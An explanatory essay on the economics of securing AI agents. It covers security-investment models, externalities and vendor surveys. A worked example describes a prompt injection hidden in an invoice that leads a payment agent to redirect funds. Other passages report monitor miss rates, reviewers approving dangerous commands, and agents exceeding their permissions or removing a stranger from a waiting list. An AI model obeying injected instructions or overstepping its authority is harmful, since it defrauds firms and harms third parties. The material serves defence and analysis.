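# Why firms under-invest in securing AI agents when competition pushes them to adopt

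## What is agent security, and how much of it is enough?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code, web browsers or payment accounts. If a customer complains about a late refund, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. Staff may learn of it only from the records. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that developers aim to build agents that take general instructions and then form and carry out complex plans by themselves, including plans that involve transactions with other people and firms.

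Agent security consists of measures that keep an AI agent within the limits its owner meant to set. Outsiders may try to push an agent past those limits, but it may also exceed them without an attacker. Security measures cost money, and many make the agent slower or less useful, so no firm would want an unlimited amount. Judging whether firms buy too little therefore requires economics as well as engineering, and some idea of what the right amount would be.

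### Authority and the parties involved

How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its authority, meaning the data, accounts and actions it has permission to use. An agent that can only read a price list can at worst misreport prices, while an agent with access to the finance system can send money to the wrong people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

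Several parties influence what an agent does. The developer trains the AI model behind the agent, the vendor builds that model into a product and sells it, and the deployer is the firm that uses the product in its own business. One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Anyone else the agent's actions can affect is a third party. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant, while booking gym classes for its user in Australia, had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. The other customer was a third party who had not chosen the agent and could not secure it.

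### How an attack reaches the money

A hypothetical furniture maker buys an agent for the routine job of handling supplier invoices. The agent has permission to read the accounts inbox, open attachments, look up purchase orders, correct supplier records and send payments below a set limit. Normally, when an invoice for timber arrives, the agent matches it to an order and pays it on time.

Then an attacker emails an invoice that looks like the timber supplier's. The attacker has hidden instructions in the attachment, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record and pay the outstanding balance today. The agent reads the instructions, changes the record and pays. Security specialists call this a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys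 the attacker. The attacker needed no password and never broke into the company's network.

The weakness comes from the way language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack completely, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the firm's rules and the attacker's invoice as one run of text and predicts what should follow, and nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from content. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and advises firms to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. If a system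 cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Recent models resist these attacks much better than that account might suggest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With an automated check on the agent's actions, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded with a comparable check and 19% without one. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of a few per thousand. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can send invoices for free.

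The furniture maker's money is gone, and the real timber supplier is still waiting to be paid. The payment log shows a routine transaction by an authorised agent, so it may be some time before anyone checks it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

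### What security spending buys

A firm can start by limiting the agent's permissions. If the agent could prepare payments but not edit bank details, the false invoice would have done much less damage. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No firm lets strangers edit its supplier records, so an agent that reads strangers' email should not be able to edit them either. But an employee must then make genuine changes by hand, and somebody has to work out which permissions each agent needs and keep the list up to date.

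Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests a design that fixes every consequential action before the agent reads any outside material, and allows a payment or message only if the user's own request states the recipient, the amount and similar details. The paper compares this design with four earlier defences, Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT and CaMeL, on 15 openly available models doing simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The last column of the table counts tokens, the word fragments AI providers usually bill by.

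| Defence | How it limits the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Checks each action against a list of privileges | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Follows a plan made before any outside text arrives | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a planned sequence | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
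| CaMeL | Tracks where every piece of data came from | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Allows only targets that the user stated | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

The loss of usefulness is probably smaller for a firm that runs a leading commercial model. Thirteen of the 15 models tested were small, and Xu and colleagues trace most of CapLite's shortfall to poor planning by those models. In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the plan left out an action the task needed. With an invoice agent, however, CapLite would also stop to ask a person to confirm the amount due and the account number, because these usually appear in the invoice and not in the user's request.

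Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, so that a compromised agent cannot reach the rest of the firm's systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but high-maintenance, since staff must configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data inside the agent can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that an undefended agent took 11 to 14 seconds per task, a lighter check took about three times as long, and CaMeL and IPIGuard took ten to a hundred times as long. A delay of several minutes hardly matters to a firm that pays its invoices overnight, but it would make an agent that talks to customers unusable.

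Monitoring tries to catch bad inputs or actions as they happen, and its drawbacks depend on how strict the firm makes it. In a comparison in *ActGuard* (2026), one filter cut successful attacks from 51% to 1.4%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 35% to below 1%. Another filter cut the computing bill by 95%, largely because the agent gave up on most of its work. Anthropic tuned its own monitor to block less. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. Somebody also has to store and read the agents' logs, which are long and repetitive.

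The evidence for human approval, the safeguard many managers would try first, is discouraging. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one such request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The interruptions also appear to reduce output. Among business customers, users of the automated check completed about 25% more units of code. However, Anthropic sells that check, the testers were not guarding their own systems, and the customers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so people do pay attention when the question is rare and substantial.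 A finance manager who approves three large payments a day is therefore better placed to catch a bad request than a programmer who clicks through a hundred prompts.

Testing takes specialists' time and can delay a launch. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic strengthened its monitor against simulated attacks and cut the share of attacks the monitor missed from 12% to 7%. Incident response is the ability to revoke an agent's access, recall a payment, restore a record and warn the people affected. A firm pays for this ability even in years without an incident, and it mostly reduces the loss from a breach while leaving the chance of one about the same.

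### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, supplied what became the standard way of asking how much of this a firm should buy. The firm chooses an amount z to spend on security. S(z) is the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z, and v is that chance if it spends nothing. L is the firm's loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. The firm wants to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

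S(z) × L + z

An extra dollar of security is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount, z\*, is the point at which the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

−S′(z\*) × L = 1

Here S′ is the rate at which the breach chance changes as spending rises. It is negative, because spending lowers the chance.

As an invented example, suppose that an attack on the furniture maker is certain and succeeds with probability S(z) = 0.4/(1 + z/100,000), where z is the firm's security spending in dollars. A successful attack costs the firm $10 million, so with no spending it has a 40% chance of a breach and expects to lose $4 million. The first dollar of security reduces the expected loss by about $40. Once the firm has spent $200,000, a further dollar saves about $4.40, and at about $532,000 it saves one dollar. The firm should stop there, with a 6.3% chance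 of a breach.

That budget is 13% of the $4 million expected loss, a low share that is typical of the model. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive security spending is. They proved that in both families the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without spending. The furniture maker's function is in the first family with β = 1, which lowers the ceiling to 25%.

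The 37% figure depends on the model's assumptions, though practitioners sometimes quote it as a general rule. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar spent reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings the chance to zero. Later theorists relaxed one of the model's conditions and found cases in which the best spending approaches the full expected loss. The model covers a single period, a single threat, and a firm that cares only about average outcomes, not the risk of ruin. It leaves out catastrophic losses and investments that protect several assets with correlated risks. It also assumes that the firm knows S, which is hard to measure for agents.

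Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has basic security and is deciding how much to add. But a firm deploying its first agent may have to pay the fixed costs of identity controls, logging and a closed environment before it gets any protection. Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost makes the best investment zero, which might be the case for a small business with one agent and one part-time technician.

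The model also takes the firm's vulnerability and potential loss as given, whereas a deployer largely chooses both when it decides what authority to grant. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models that choice. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. (This α is unrelated to Gordon and Loeb's.) The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), so it rises with deployment and falls with spending. The damage is λαθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ reflects how poorly the firm can contain a breach, so wider deployment also increases the damage. If λ is high, a more capable AI can lead a sensible firm to deploy less of it, because the added security burden outweighs the added productivity.

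That result depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems wider authority because their controls cannot yet separate capability from authority. Where controls can separate them, the result weakens or disappears. Either way, a firm can withhold authority from an agent instead of spending money on security. To compare the two options fairly, z has to include the value of the work the agent no longer does and the time staff spend waiting for it. Otherwise, the tightest permissions would always look like the cheapest form of security.

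### When part of the loss falls on others

So far L has included only the firm's own loss. When an attacker misuses the furniture maker's agent, suppliers may go unpaid, customers' details may be sold, and the attacker may use the company's email account to deceive other firms. Economists call these costs externalities because they result from the firm's choice but fall on others and do not enter the firm's accounts.

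In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors extended their model to include losses to others. If E is this external loss, the best spending for everyone together minimises S(z) × (L + E) + z, and the last dollar spent should reduce the expected loss across all parties by one dollar. They showed that counting the external loss raises the best spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss, again for the kinds of function they had studied.

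Under-investment here means spending less on security than the amount that would minimise the total expected cost to everyone affected, not only to the firm. A firm can under-invest without making a mistake. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) makes the same point about cybersecurity in general, warning that externalities may lead private firms to under-invest rationally.

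Suppose that a breach at the furniture maker also costs other people $20 million, a figure that is invented like the others. The table shows how this cost changes the calculations.

| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to others | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $4.00m | $8.00m | $12.00m |
| $532,000 (best for the firm) | 6.3% | $0.63m | $1.26m | $2.43m |
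| $995,000 (best for everyone) | 3.7% | $0.37m | $0.73m | $2.09m |
| $2,000,000 | 1.9% | $0.19m | $0.38m | $2.57m |

The firm under-invests by about $463,000. Spending that much more would reduce other people's expected losses by about $535,000 and its own by about $267,000. The combined savings would exceed the cost, but the firm itself would be roughly $196,000 worse off. A manager who answers to shareholders therefore has a reason to refuse, and better information about the risk would not change that.

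Even the best budget leaves a 3.7% chance of a $30 million loss. Spending $2 million lowers the chance to 1.9%, but the total cost is then higher than if the firm had spent $532,000, the amount it would choose if it considered only its own interest. A breach is therefore weak evidence that a firm spent too little, and a firm that has never been breached may still be spending too little.

Firms can also spend less on security than their own interests justify. If the furniture maker spent only $300,000 because nobody there had thought about hidden text in invoices, about $232,000 of the gap would be a mistake that better advice could correct. The other $463,000 would remain until something made the firm count other people's losses as its own.

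## Do firms that deploy agents spend too little on security?

The furniture maker's shortfall was easy to calculate because the example used invented figures for the chance of a breach and for everyone's losses. Real firms that deploy agents rarely have such figures. Most of the evidence about them comes from surveys of which controls they use, and security vendors paid for most of those surveys. The surveys are fairly good evidence that many firms control their agents loosely, but much weaker evidence that these firms spend too little, because loose controls can be a sensible way to save money where little can go wrong.

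### How tightly firms control their agents

Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, as finding that 74% of organisations give agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% apply access controls consistently. The original results are milder. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the answers of 228 IT and security professionals whom the Alliance surveyed online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

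The 74% is the share of respondents who agreed that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Only 21% agreed strongly, and 53% agreed somewhat. These are opinions, which nobody checked by inspecting agents' permissions. The 22% is the share who said their organisation applied its access rules to agents "very consistently". Another 32% answered "mostly", so just over half chose one of the two best answers. A further 18% said "somewhat", 14% said "not at all" and 14% did not know.

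The answers about specific practices are more useful. Only 36% of organisations gave an agent its own dedicated identity, while 43% let agents use a shared service account and 31% let them act under an employee's identity (some organisations did more than one of these). Under the last arrangement, the furniture maker's invoice agent would use the finance manager's login and have all of the manager's permissions, and the payment log might not show which of the two had paid a bill. A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never did. But 59% had policies restricting sensitive actions, and 53% required human approval for them. Many of these organisations had evidently thought about the danger, even if they had not rebuilt their account systems for agents.

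Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. The security company Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 94% were confident their own agents had no more access than needed. That is nearly the opposite of Baron's result, perhaps because people judge their own agents more favourably than agents in general. Yet only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions a task requires, so at least 61% were confident without following the practice that would justify it.

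Monitoring also appears to be patchy. In a late 2025 survey by the security vendor Akto, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), 38% of organisations monitored their agents' decisions from end to end, and one in five had deployed agents with no guardrails or monitoring. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covered more than 300 security executives, fewer than half of whom could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits when executives worry about this.

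Estimates of how many firms have had an incident vary widely. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a second Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, which the vendor Token Security funded. Nearly two-thirds of its 418 respondents reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. Among those with incidents, 61% had data exposed and 43% had operations disrupted. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a third survey, which the vendor Zenity commissioned. In that survey, 47% reported an incident and 53% said that agents had exceeded their permissions. Differences in the samples or in what counts as an incident could explain the gap between the two incident rates. These percentages count organisations, so a company with one trivial incident among a thousand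 agents weighs as much as one that lost its customer database.

Official guidance supports the same conclusion, and the agencies that wrote it have no products to sell. The Australian Signals Directorate, with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) and other counterparts, says organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" when they design agent systems. One example is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies give no numbers, so this is expert judgement rather than measurement. They also describe gaps in the available security tools, immature standards, and test methods that can miss critical problems. Some controls may therefore be weak because good products are scarce, which a larger budget would not fix straight away.

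The same guidance advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. That is reasonable for a power station, but the guidance does not account for the benefits a firm gives up by following it, so a firm that ignores part of it has not necessarily made a bad investment decision.

### IBM's 97% figure

Another much-quoted figure, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), is that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. Only 13% of them, about 78 organisations, reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, so the 97% refers to about 76 organisations. The figure also covers all kinds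 of AI, not just agents.

The 2025 report does not give the share of the other 522 organisations that also lacked these controls, so readers can't tell whether missing controls made an AI breach more likely. If 97% of those organisations lacked them too, the controls would have no visible connection with AI breaches, whereas the connection would be strong if only half did.

IBM's 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of that edition, gives the main results for 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21% had an AI-related incident, and 92% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the breakdown would be roughly as follows.

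| | Had AI access controls | Lacked them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related incident | 10 | 116 | 126 |
| Other breaches only | 231 | 245 | 476 |
| Total | 241 | 361 | 602 |

About 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related incident, compared with 32% of those without. This is better evidence than the 97% figure, but the true difference is probably smaller. The 92% figure refers to "proper" controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models, while the 40% figure refers to any access controls. An organisation with weak controls could therefore be counted as having controls in one question and lacking them in the other. People who have just investigated an incident are also more likely to call their controls improper.

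Ponemon chose the organisations in its sample by judgement, not at random, and its researchers think the selection leans towards those with mature security programmes. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the sample excludes any firm whose controls stopped every attack. IBM also sells identity and encryption products, the kind of product the findings favour.

Between the two editions, strict approval of AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%, and regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. The study draws a new sample each year, so these changes do not show that any particular firm relaxed its rules.

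### Deploying over security objections

Some executives approve AI projects that worry them. In Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. The question seems to have been broad. According to *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026), it covered AI initiatives that posed potential security or compliance risks, which could include nearly any AI project. Respondents who felt pressure also may not have given in to it. The one in seven who described their concerns as "extreme" but overridden are stronger evidence. Trend Micro sells AI security. Its survey covered AI in general, so the share for agents could be higher or lower.

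*The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (WitnessAI, 2026) reports a smaller poll that dealt with agents directly. The Harris Poll surveyed 300 senior decision-makers in spring 2026, a third of them top executives and the rest vice presidents. Although 91% were concerned that agents increase financial risk, 64% believed the value of agents outweighed it. WitnessAI, another security vendor, presents this as a failure of financial risk management, but it could equally be an ordinary business judgement that the risk is worth taking. However, an executive who compares the value to the firm with the risk to the firm may not count the risk to customers and suppliers.

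A firm that overrules a security objection may still have made the right decision. A security chief is likely to be blamed for a breach but get little credit for a useful product that launches on time, and so has a reason to object too often. A sales director has the opposite bias. A survey of either group records only one side of the argument inside the firm, and judging who was right would require data on later losses and profits.

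### Evidence of caution and rising spending

Many firms are holding agents back. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals for the vendor Apono, in which most said they were slowing agent projects because of the risk. Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 enterprise buyers similarly found that security concerns were stalling adoption. These sponsors also sell security products, and a vendor can profit as much from a report that customers are too frightened to buy agents without protection as from one that customers are careless. Any discount for the sponsor's interest should therefore apply to both kinds of survey.

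Firms that do use agents often limit them. Only 13% of respondents to the Token Security survey reported fully autonomous agents, according to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance survey*. Another 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. But the Claude Code experiments showed that people approve most of what an agent asks to do, so some of this review may offer little protection. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after anyone needs them.

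Agents that behave unreliably put customers off even when no attacker is involved. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, published in August 2026, argues that many firms cannot handle this unpredictability. It quotes Jared Sine of GoDaddy, a company working on the problem, as saying that one snake bite is enough to keep a customer from ever returning. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, reports that JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorised third-party agents from customer accounts in October 2026, while continuing to build their own. The block shows that both firms take the risk from outside agents seriously, but it doesn't show how well they control the agents they build.

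Spending plans are growing as well. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that more than half of breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools, an 88% increase on the year before. It also reports that 85% planned to raise security spending in response to the most advanced AI models, but ComplexDiscovery points out that this figure covers only about 356 organisations, which answered a follow-up survey and already knew of the threat. In the full sample, 64% planned to spend more after their breach, compared with 49% in 2025 and 63% in 2024, so the 2026 figure looks like a return to the 2024 level. These figures measure plans, not actual spending, and some of the money will go towards defending ordinary systems against attackers who use AI.

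Investors expect spending on cybersecurity to boom. The Economist reports that by August 2026 the share prices of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the two biggest cybersecurity firms, had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Cyera, which sells protection against data leaks and unauthorised tool use, had quadrupled in value to $12 billion in 18 months. Even if investors are right, higher spending would not show that firms spend enough, because a firm that doubles its security budget while giving its agents five times as much authority may end up further from the right amount.

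### What would show under-investment

A firm can have weak controls, many incidents or a small security budget without under-investing. Controls cost money, and some agents can do little damage. Even the best budget leaves some risk, and a firm with more agents will usually have more incidents. A firm with a small budget may keep its agents away from anything valuable. Choi models yearly security spending separately from the underlying design of a firm's systems, such as how well it divides up its data and limits privileges. A firm that inherited a good design can be well protected on a small budget.

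A firm spends too little on security if another dollar of it would save everyone affected more than a dollar in expected losses. Baron reports survey answers on how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Of the respondents, 17% said less than a day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, 7% said more than ten and 32% were unsure. Suppose the work takes five days and an engineer costs $1,000 a day, an invented but plausible rate. Authentication then costs $5,000 per agent. IBM's 2026 edition puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, so authentication would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a breach by about a tenth of a percentage point.

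That seems well worth the money for one agent with access to payments, but a firm that did the same work for 300 agents would spend $1.5 million, and the chance of a breach would have to fall by about 30 percentage points to justify it. A firm would probably do best to start with the agents that have the most authority. IBM's average counts only the breached organisation's own costs for detection, notification, response and lost business. Adding customers' and suppliers' losses would lower the reduction needed, perhaps by a lot.

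The surveys are not enough to complete this calculation, because none of them measures how much a control lowers the chance of a breach. IBM's data can't show this, since every organisation in its study was breached, but they give a partial estimate of how controls affect the size of the loss. In the 2026 edition, organisations with identity and access management, the systems that decide who may use what, had breach costs about $226,000 lower than average. ComplexDiscovery cautions that this is an association. Well-run firms may both buy such systems and contain breaches faster for other reasons. A full calculation would also subtract the price of the systems from any saving.

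A convincing study would follow firms with and without breaches. It would record how much authority their agents have, what the firms spend on security (including staff time and the value of work they withhold from agents), and what incidents cost them and others. Firms that expect attacks tend to spend more, which can make security spending look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, a large company could introduce a new control in randomly chosen departments first and compare their losses with those of departments that don't have it yet. Serious breaches are rare, so several companies might have to pool their results.

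None of the surveys described here does this. Choi models how deployment, security spending and losses are related, and finds that losses to others widen the range of conditions in which less deployment would be better for society. But Choi does not estimate those losses, and notes that the IBM and Cloud Security Alliance figures are consistent with the model's central assumption without proving it.

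The surveys most strongly suggest under-investment where a control is cheap and the firm seems never to have made a decision about it. When an agent works under a manager's login, or with a password of unknown age, the cause looks more like neglect than a deliberate effort to save money. Some of the respondents who did not know may have had colleagues who did, but this is unlikely to explain all of them. Such neglect would be under-investment even by the firm's own standards. The surveys provide much less evidence about under-investment that profits the firm, which depends on how much of the loss others bear.

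## Who bears the loss when an agent is compromised?

In early 2000, attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian saw this as an incentive problem. Computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 for software that stops those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The computer scientist Ross Anderson reported the example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), along with the general rule that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

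Varian's dollar amounts were a guess at how people behave. For agents, the gap is often narrower because many controls protect both the firm and outsiders. If the furniture maker stops its invoice agent from editing bank details, the same rule protects its own money and the timber supplier's payment, so the supplier gets some protection without paying for it. Varian's example fits controls that protect only other people. A check on an agent's outgoing emails, for instance, would mostly help the firms an attacker might deceive with them. The furniture maker's Gordon-Loeb calculation assumed that every dollar of security lowers everyone's risk, which is why a firm thinking only of itself still spent $532,000. The same firm would spend nothing on a control that helps only outsiders.

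### Which losses come back to the deployer

| Who loses | What they can lose | How the loss can come back to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Stolen money, repair work, interrupted business | The deployer bears it directly |
| Its customers | Private data, money, time spent replacing cards and passwords | Refunds, lost custom, lawsuits, fines |
| Connected firms, such as suppliers | Late payments, intrusions into their own systems | Contract claims, worse terms, an end to the connection |
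| Strangers | Money lost to fraud, a place on a waiting list | Lawsuits or fines, if anyone traces the harm |

A deployer is more likely to bear the loss its agent causes if the victim can trace the loss to the deployer and has some leverage over it. The timber supplier knows who has not paid its invoice and can refuse to deliver more wood. A customer whose address turns up in criminal hands a year later may have given it to 20 companies, and may not know which one leaked it. Strangers are in the weakest position because they have no contract to enforce and no business to withdraw. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would first have had to find out that somebody else's AI assistant was responsible.

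In the furniture maker's case, a breach cost the firm $10 million and other people $20 million. If the firm had to pay for half of those outside losses, its best security budget would rise from $532,000 to about $794,000, more than half of the way to the $995,000 that would be best for everyone. Losing $10 million in profits because customers went elsewhere would raise the budget by the same amount, but the people whose details the attacker sold would receive nothing. A deployer can therefore have a good reason to take care even if its victims are never compensated, so knowing who paid for an incident only partly answers whether the right firm had an incentive to prevent it.

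### Interdependent security

The furniture maker's risk also depends on its suppliers' security, which its calculation left out. Its agent reads messages from suppliers, some of which will soon come from the suppliers' own agents, and an attacker who controls a supplier's agent can use it to reach the furniture maker. In a 2003 paper, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal called this kind of problem interdependent security, meaning that one firm's risk depends on how well other firms protect themselves. Their main example was airlines. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

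An example with two business partners shows the difficulty. Suppose protection costs each firm $190,000 and a breach costs $1 million. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach. It also gives its partner a 10% chance of infection, even if the partner has bought protection, because the partner's systems trust its messages. A firm can lose the $1 million only once. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

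| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $190,000 | $290,000 |
| Firm does not | $200,000 | $280,000 |

If only one firm protects itself, its expected cost is $290,000, because it pays $190,000 for protection and still faces a 10% chance of losing $1 million. If neither firm does, each has a 20% chance of a direct breach and, in the other 80% of cases, a 10% chance of infection. Each firm then has a 28% chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $280,000.

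The situation is stable if both firms protect themselves or if neither does. If both do, a firm that stopped would save $190,000 but take on an expected loss of $200,000. If neither does, a firm that started would pay $190,000 to reduce its expected loss by only $180,000. Two sensible firms can therefore get stuck with costs of $280,000 each, even though they would face only $190,000 each if both protected themselves, because neither saves money by changing its choice alone.

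Whether the two firms protect themselves depends on the price of protection. If it costs less than $180,000, each firm buys it whatever the other does. Between $180,000 and $200,000, each buys it if it trusts the other to do the same, so a believable promise is enough. Between $200,000 and $280,000, a promise no longer works. Both firms would be better off if both bought protection, but each would do better still if only the other bought it, so someone has to reward firms for buying protection or penalise them for going without.

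Protection is worth less to a firm that has more unprotected partners. If a firm has ten unprotected partners and each has a 10% chance of passing on a breach, the firm has about a 65% chance of infection whatever it spends on its own defences. Protection that would be worth $200,000 among protected partners is then worth about $70,000.

The argument so far assumes that protection does nothing against infection, which is true of only some agent controls. A filter that lets through email from known suppliers will also let through a false invoice from a supplier's hijacked account, whereas a rule that the agent may never edit bank details works no matter who sent the message. In the two-firm example, a control that stopped both direct breaches and infections would be worth $280,000 to a firm with a careless partner and $200,000 to one with a careful partner, so other firms' carelessness would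 be a reason to buy it. Limits on an agent's authority tend to stop both, which is another argument for starting with them.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the argument to many financial firms whose agents share an underlying model and can affect one another. In their model, firms under-invest in prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to how far harm at one firm can spread through the system. Prevention here means removing an agent's ability to take irreversible actions, rather than detecting such actions afterwards. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real data as an open problem. The paper therefore supports the direction of the effect but cannot be used to estimate whether a typical bank's shortfall is 5% or 50%.

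### Choi's model of deployment and security

In these examples the firm has already deployed its agent. In the model by Choi, where the firm also chooses how widely to deploy AI, it tries to maximise this profit:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

As before, α is deployment (an index, not a percentage), d is security spending, θ is the AI's capability and λ is how poorly the firm can contain a breach. The new symbol, μ, measures how ready the firm is to use AI. A firm may be readier because it has already reorganised its work, for instance. The α²/2 term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises faster as deployment spreads. The third term is the expected loss from breaches.

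Choi assumes that more capable systems get wider authority, and builds this into the damage term, λαθ. Choi first writes damage as λα multiplied by the authority that a system of capability θ receives, then sets authority equal to θ, so a system that is twice as capable can do twice the damage. The assumption fits a firm that responds to a better model by letting its invoice agent negotiate contracts as well, but not a firm that only replaces the model behind the agent, because the agent's authority stays the same.

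Security is the easier choice to solve. For a given level of deployment, the best spending is

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

as long as λθ is greater than 1. Otherwise AI-specific security is not worth buying at all. With this spending the chance of a breach comes to 1/√(λθ), in which α no longer appears: a firm that doubles its deployment also doubles its security spending, and the chance stays the same. But each unit of deployment now costs the firm √(λθ) in expected breach losses and √(λθ) − 1 in security.

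Subtracting these costs from the benefits gives the best level of deployment:

α\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

If the AI gets slightly better, each unit produces more, which raises deployment through the first θ, but each unit is also more dangerous, which lowers deployment through the last term. As long as θ is smaller than λ, the danger grows faster than the benefit, so a better AI makes the firm deploy less. Once θ passes λ, further improvements increase deployment again.

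Choi illustrates this with four industries, using IBM's 2024 breach costs to set λ. It is 1 for the average breach across all industries, 1.25 for financial services and 2 for healthcare, while μ is 2 throughout. In financial services, deployment falls slightly, from 1.88 to 1.75, as θ rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and is back up to 1.84 when θ reaches 2. In healthcare it falls by a third, from 1.50 to 1.00, before it recovers. Without any security risk, firms in both industries would choose 4.00 when θ is 2, so the risk itself reduces deployment far more than the paradox does. Choi warns that the turning points depend on how the model scales losses against productivity, and the figures are not estimates of what banks or hospitals do.

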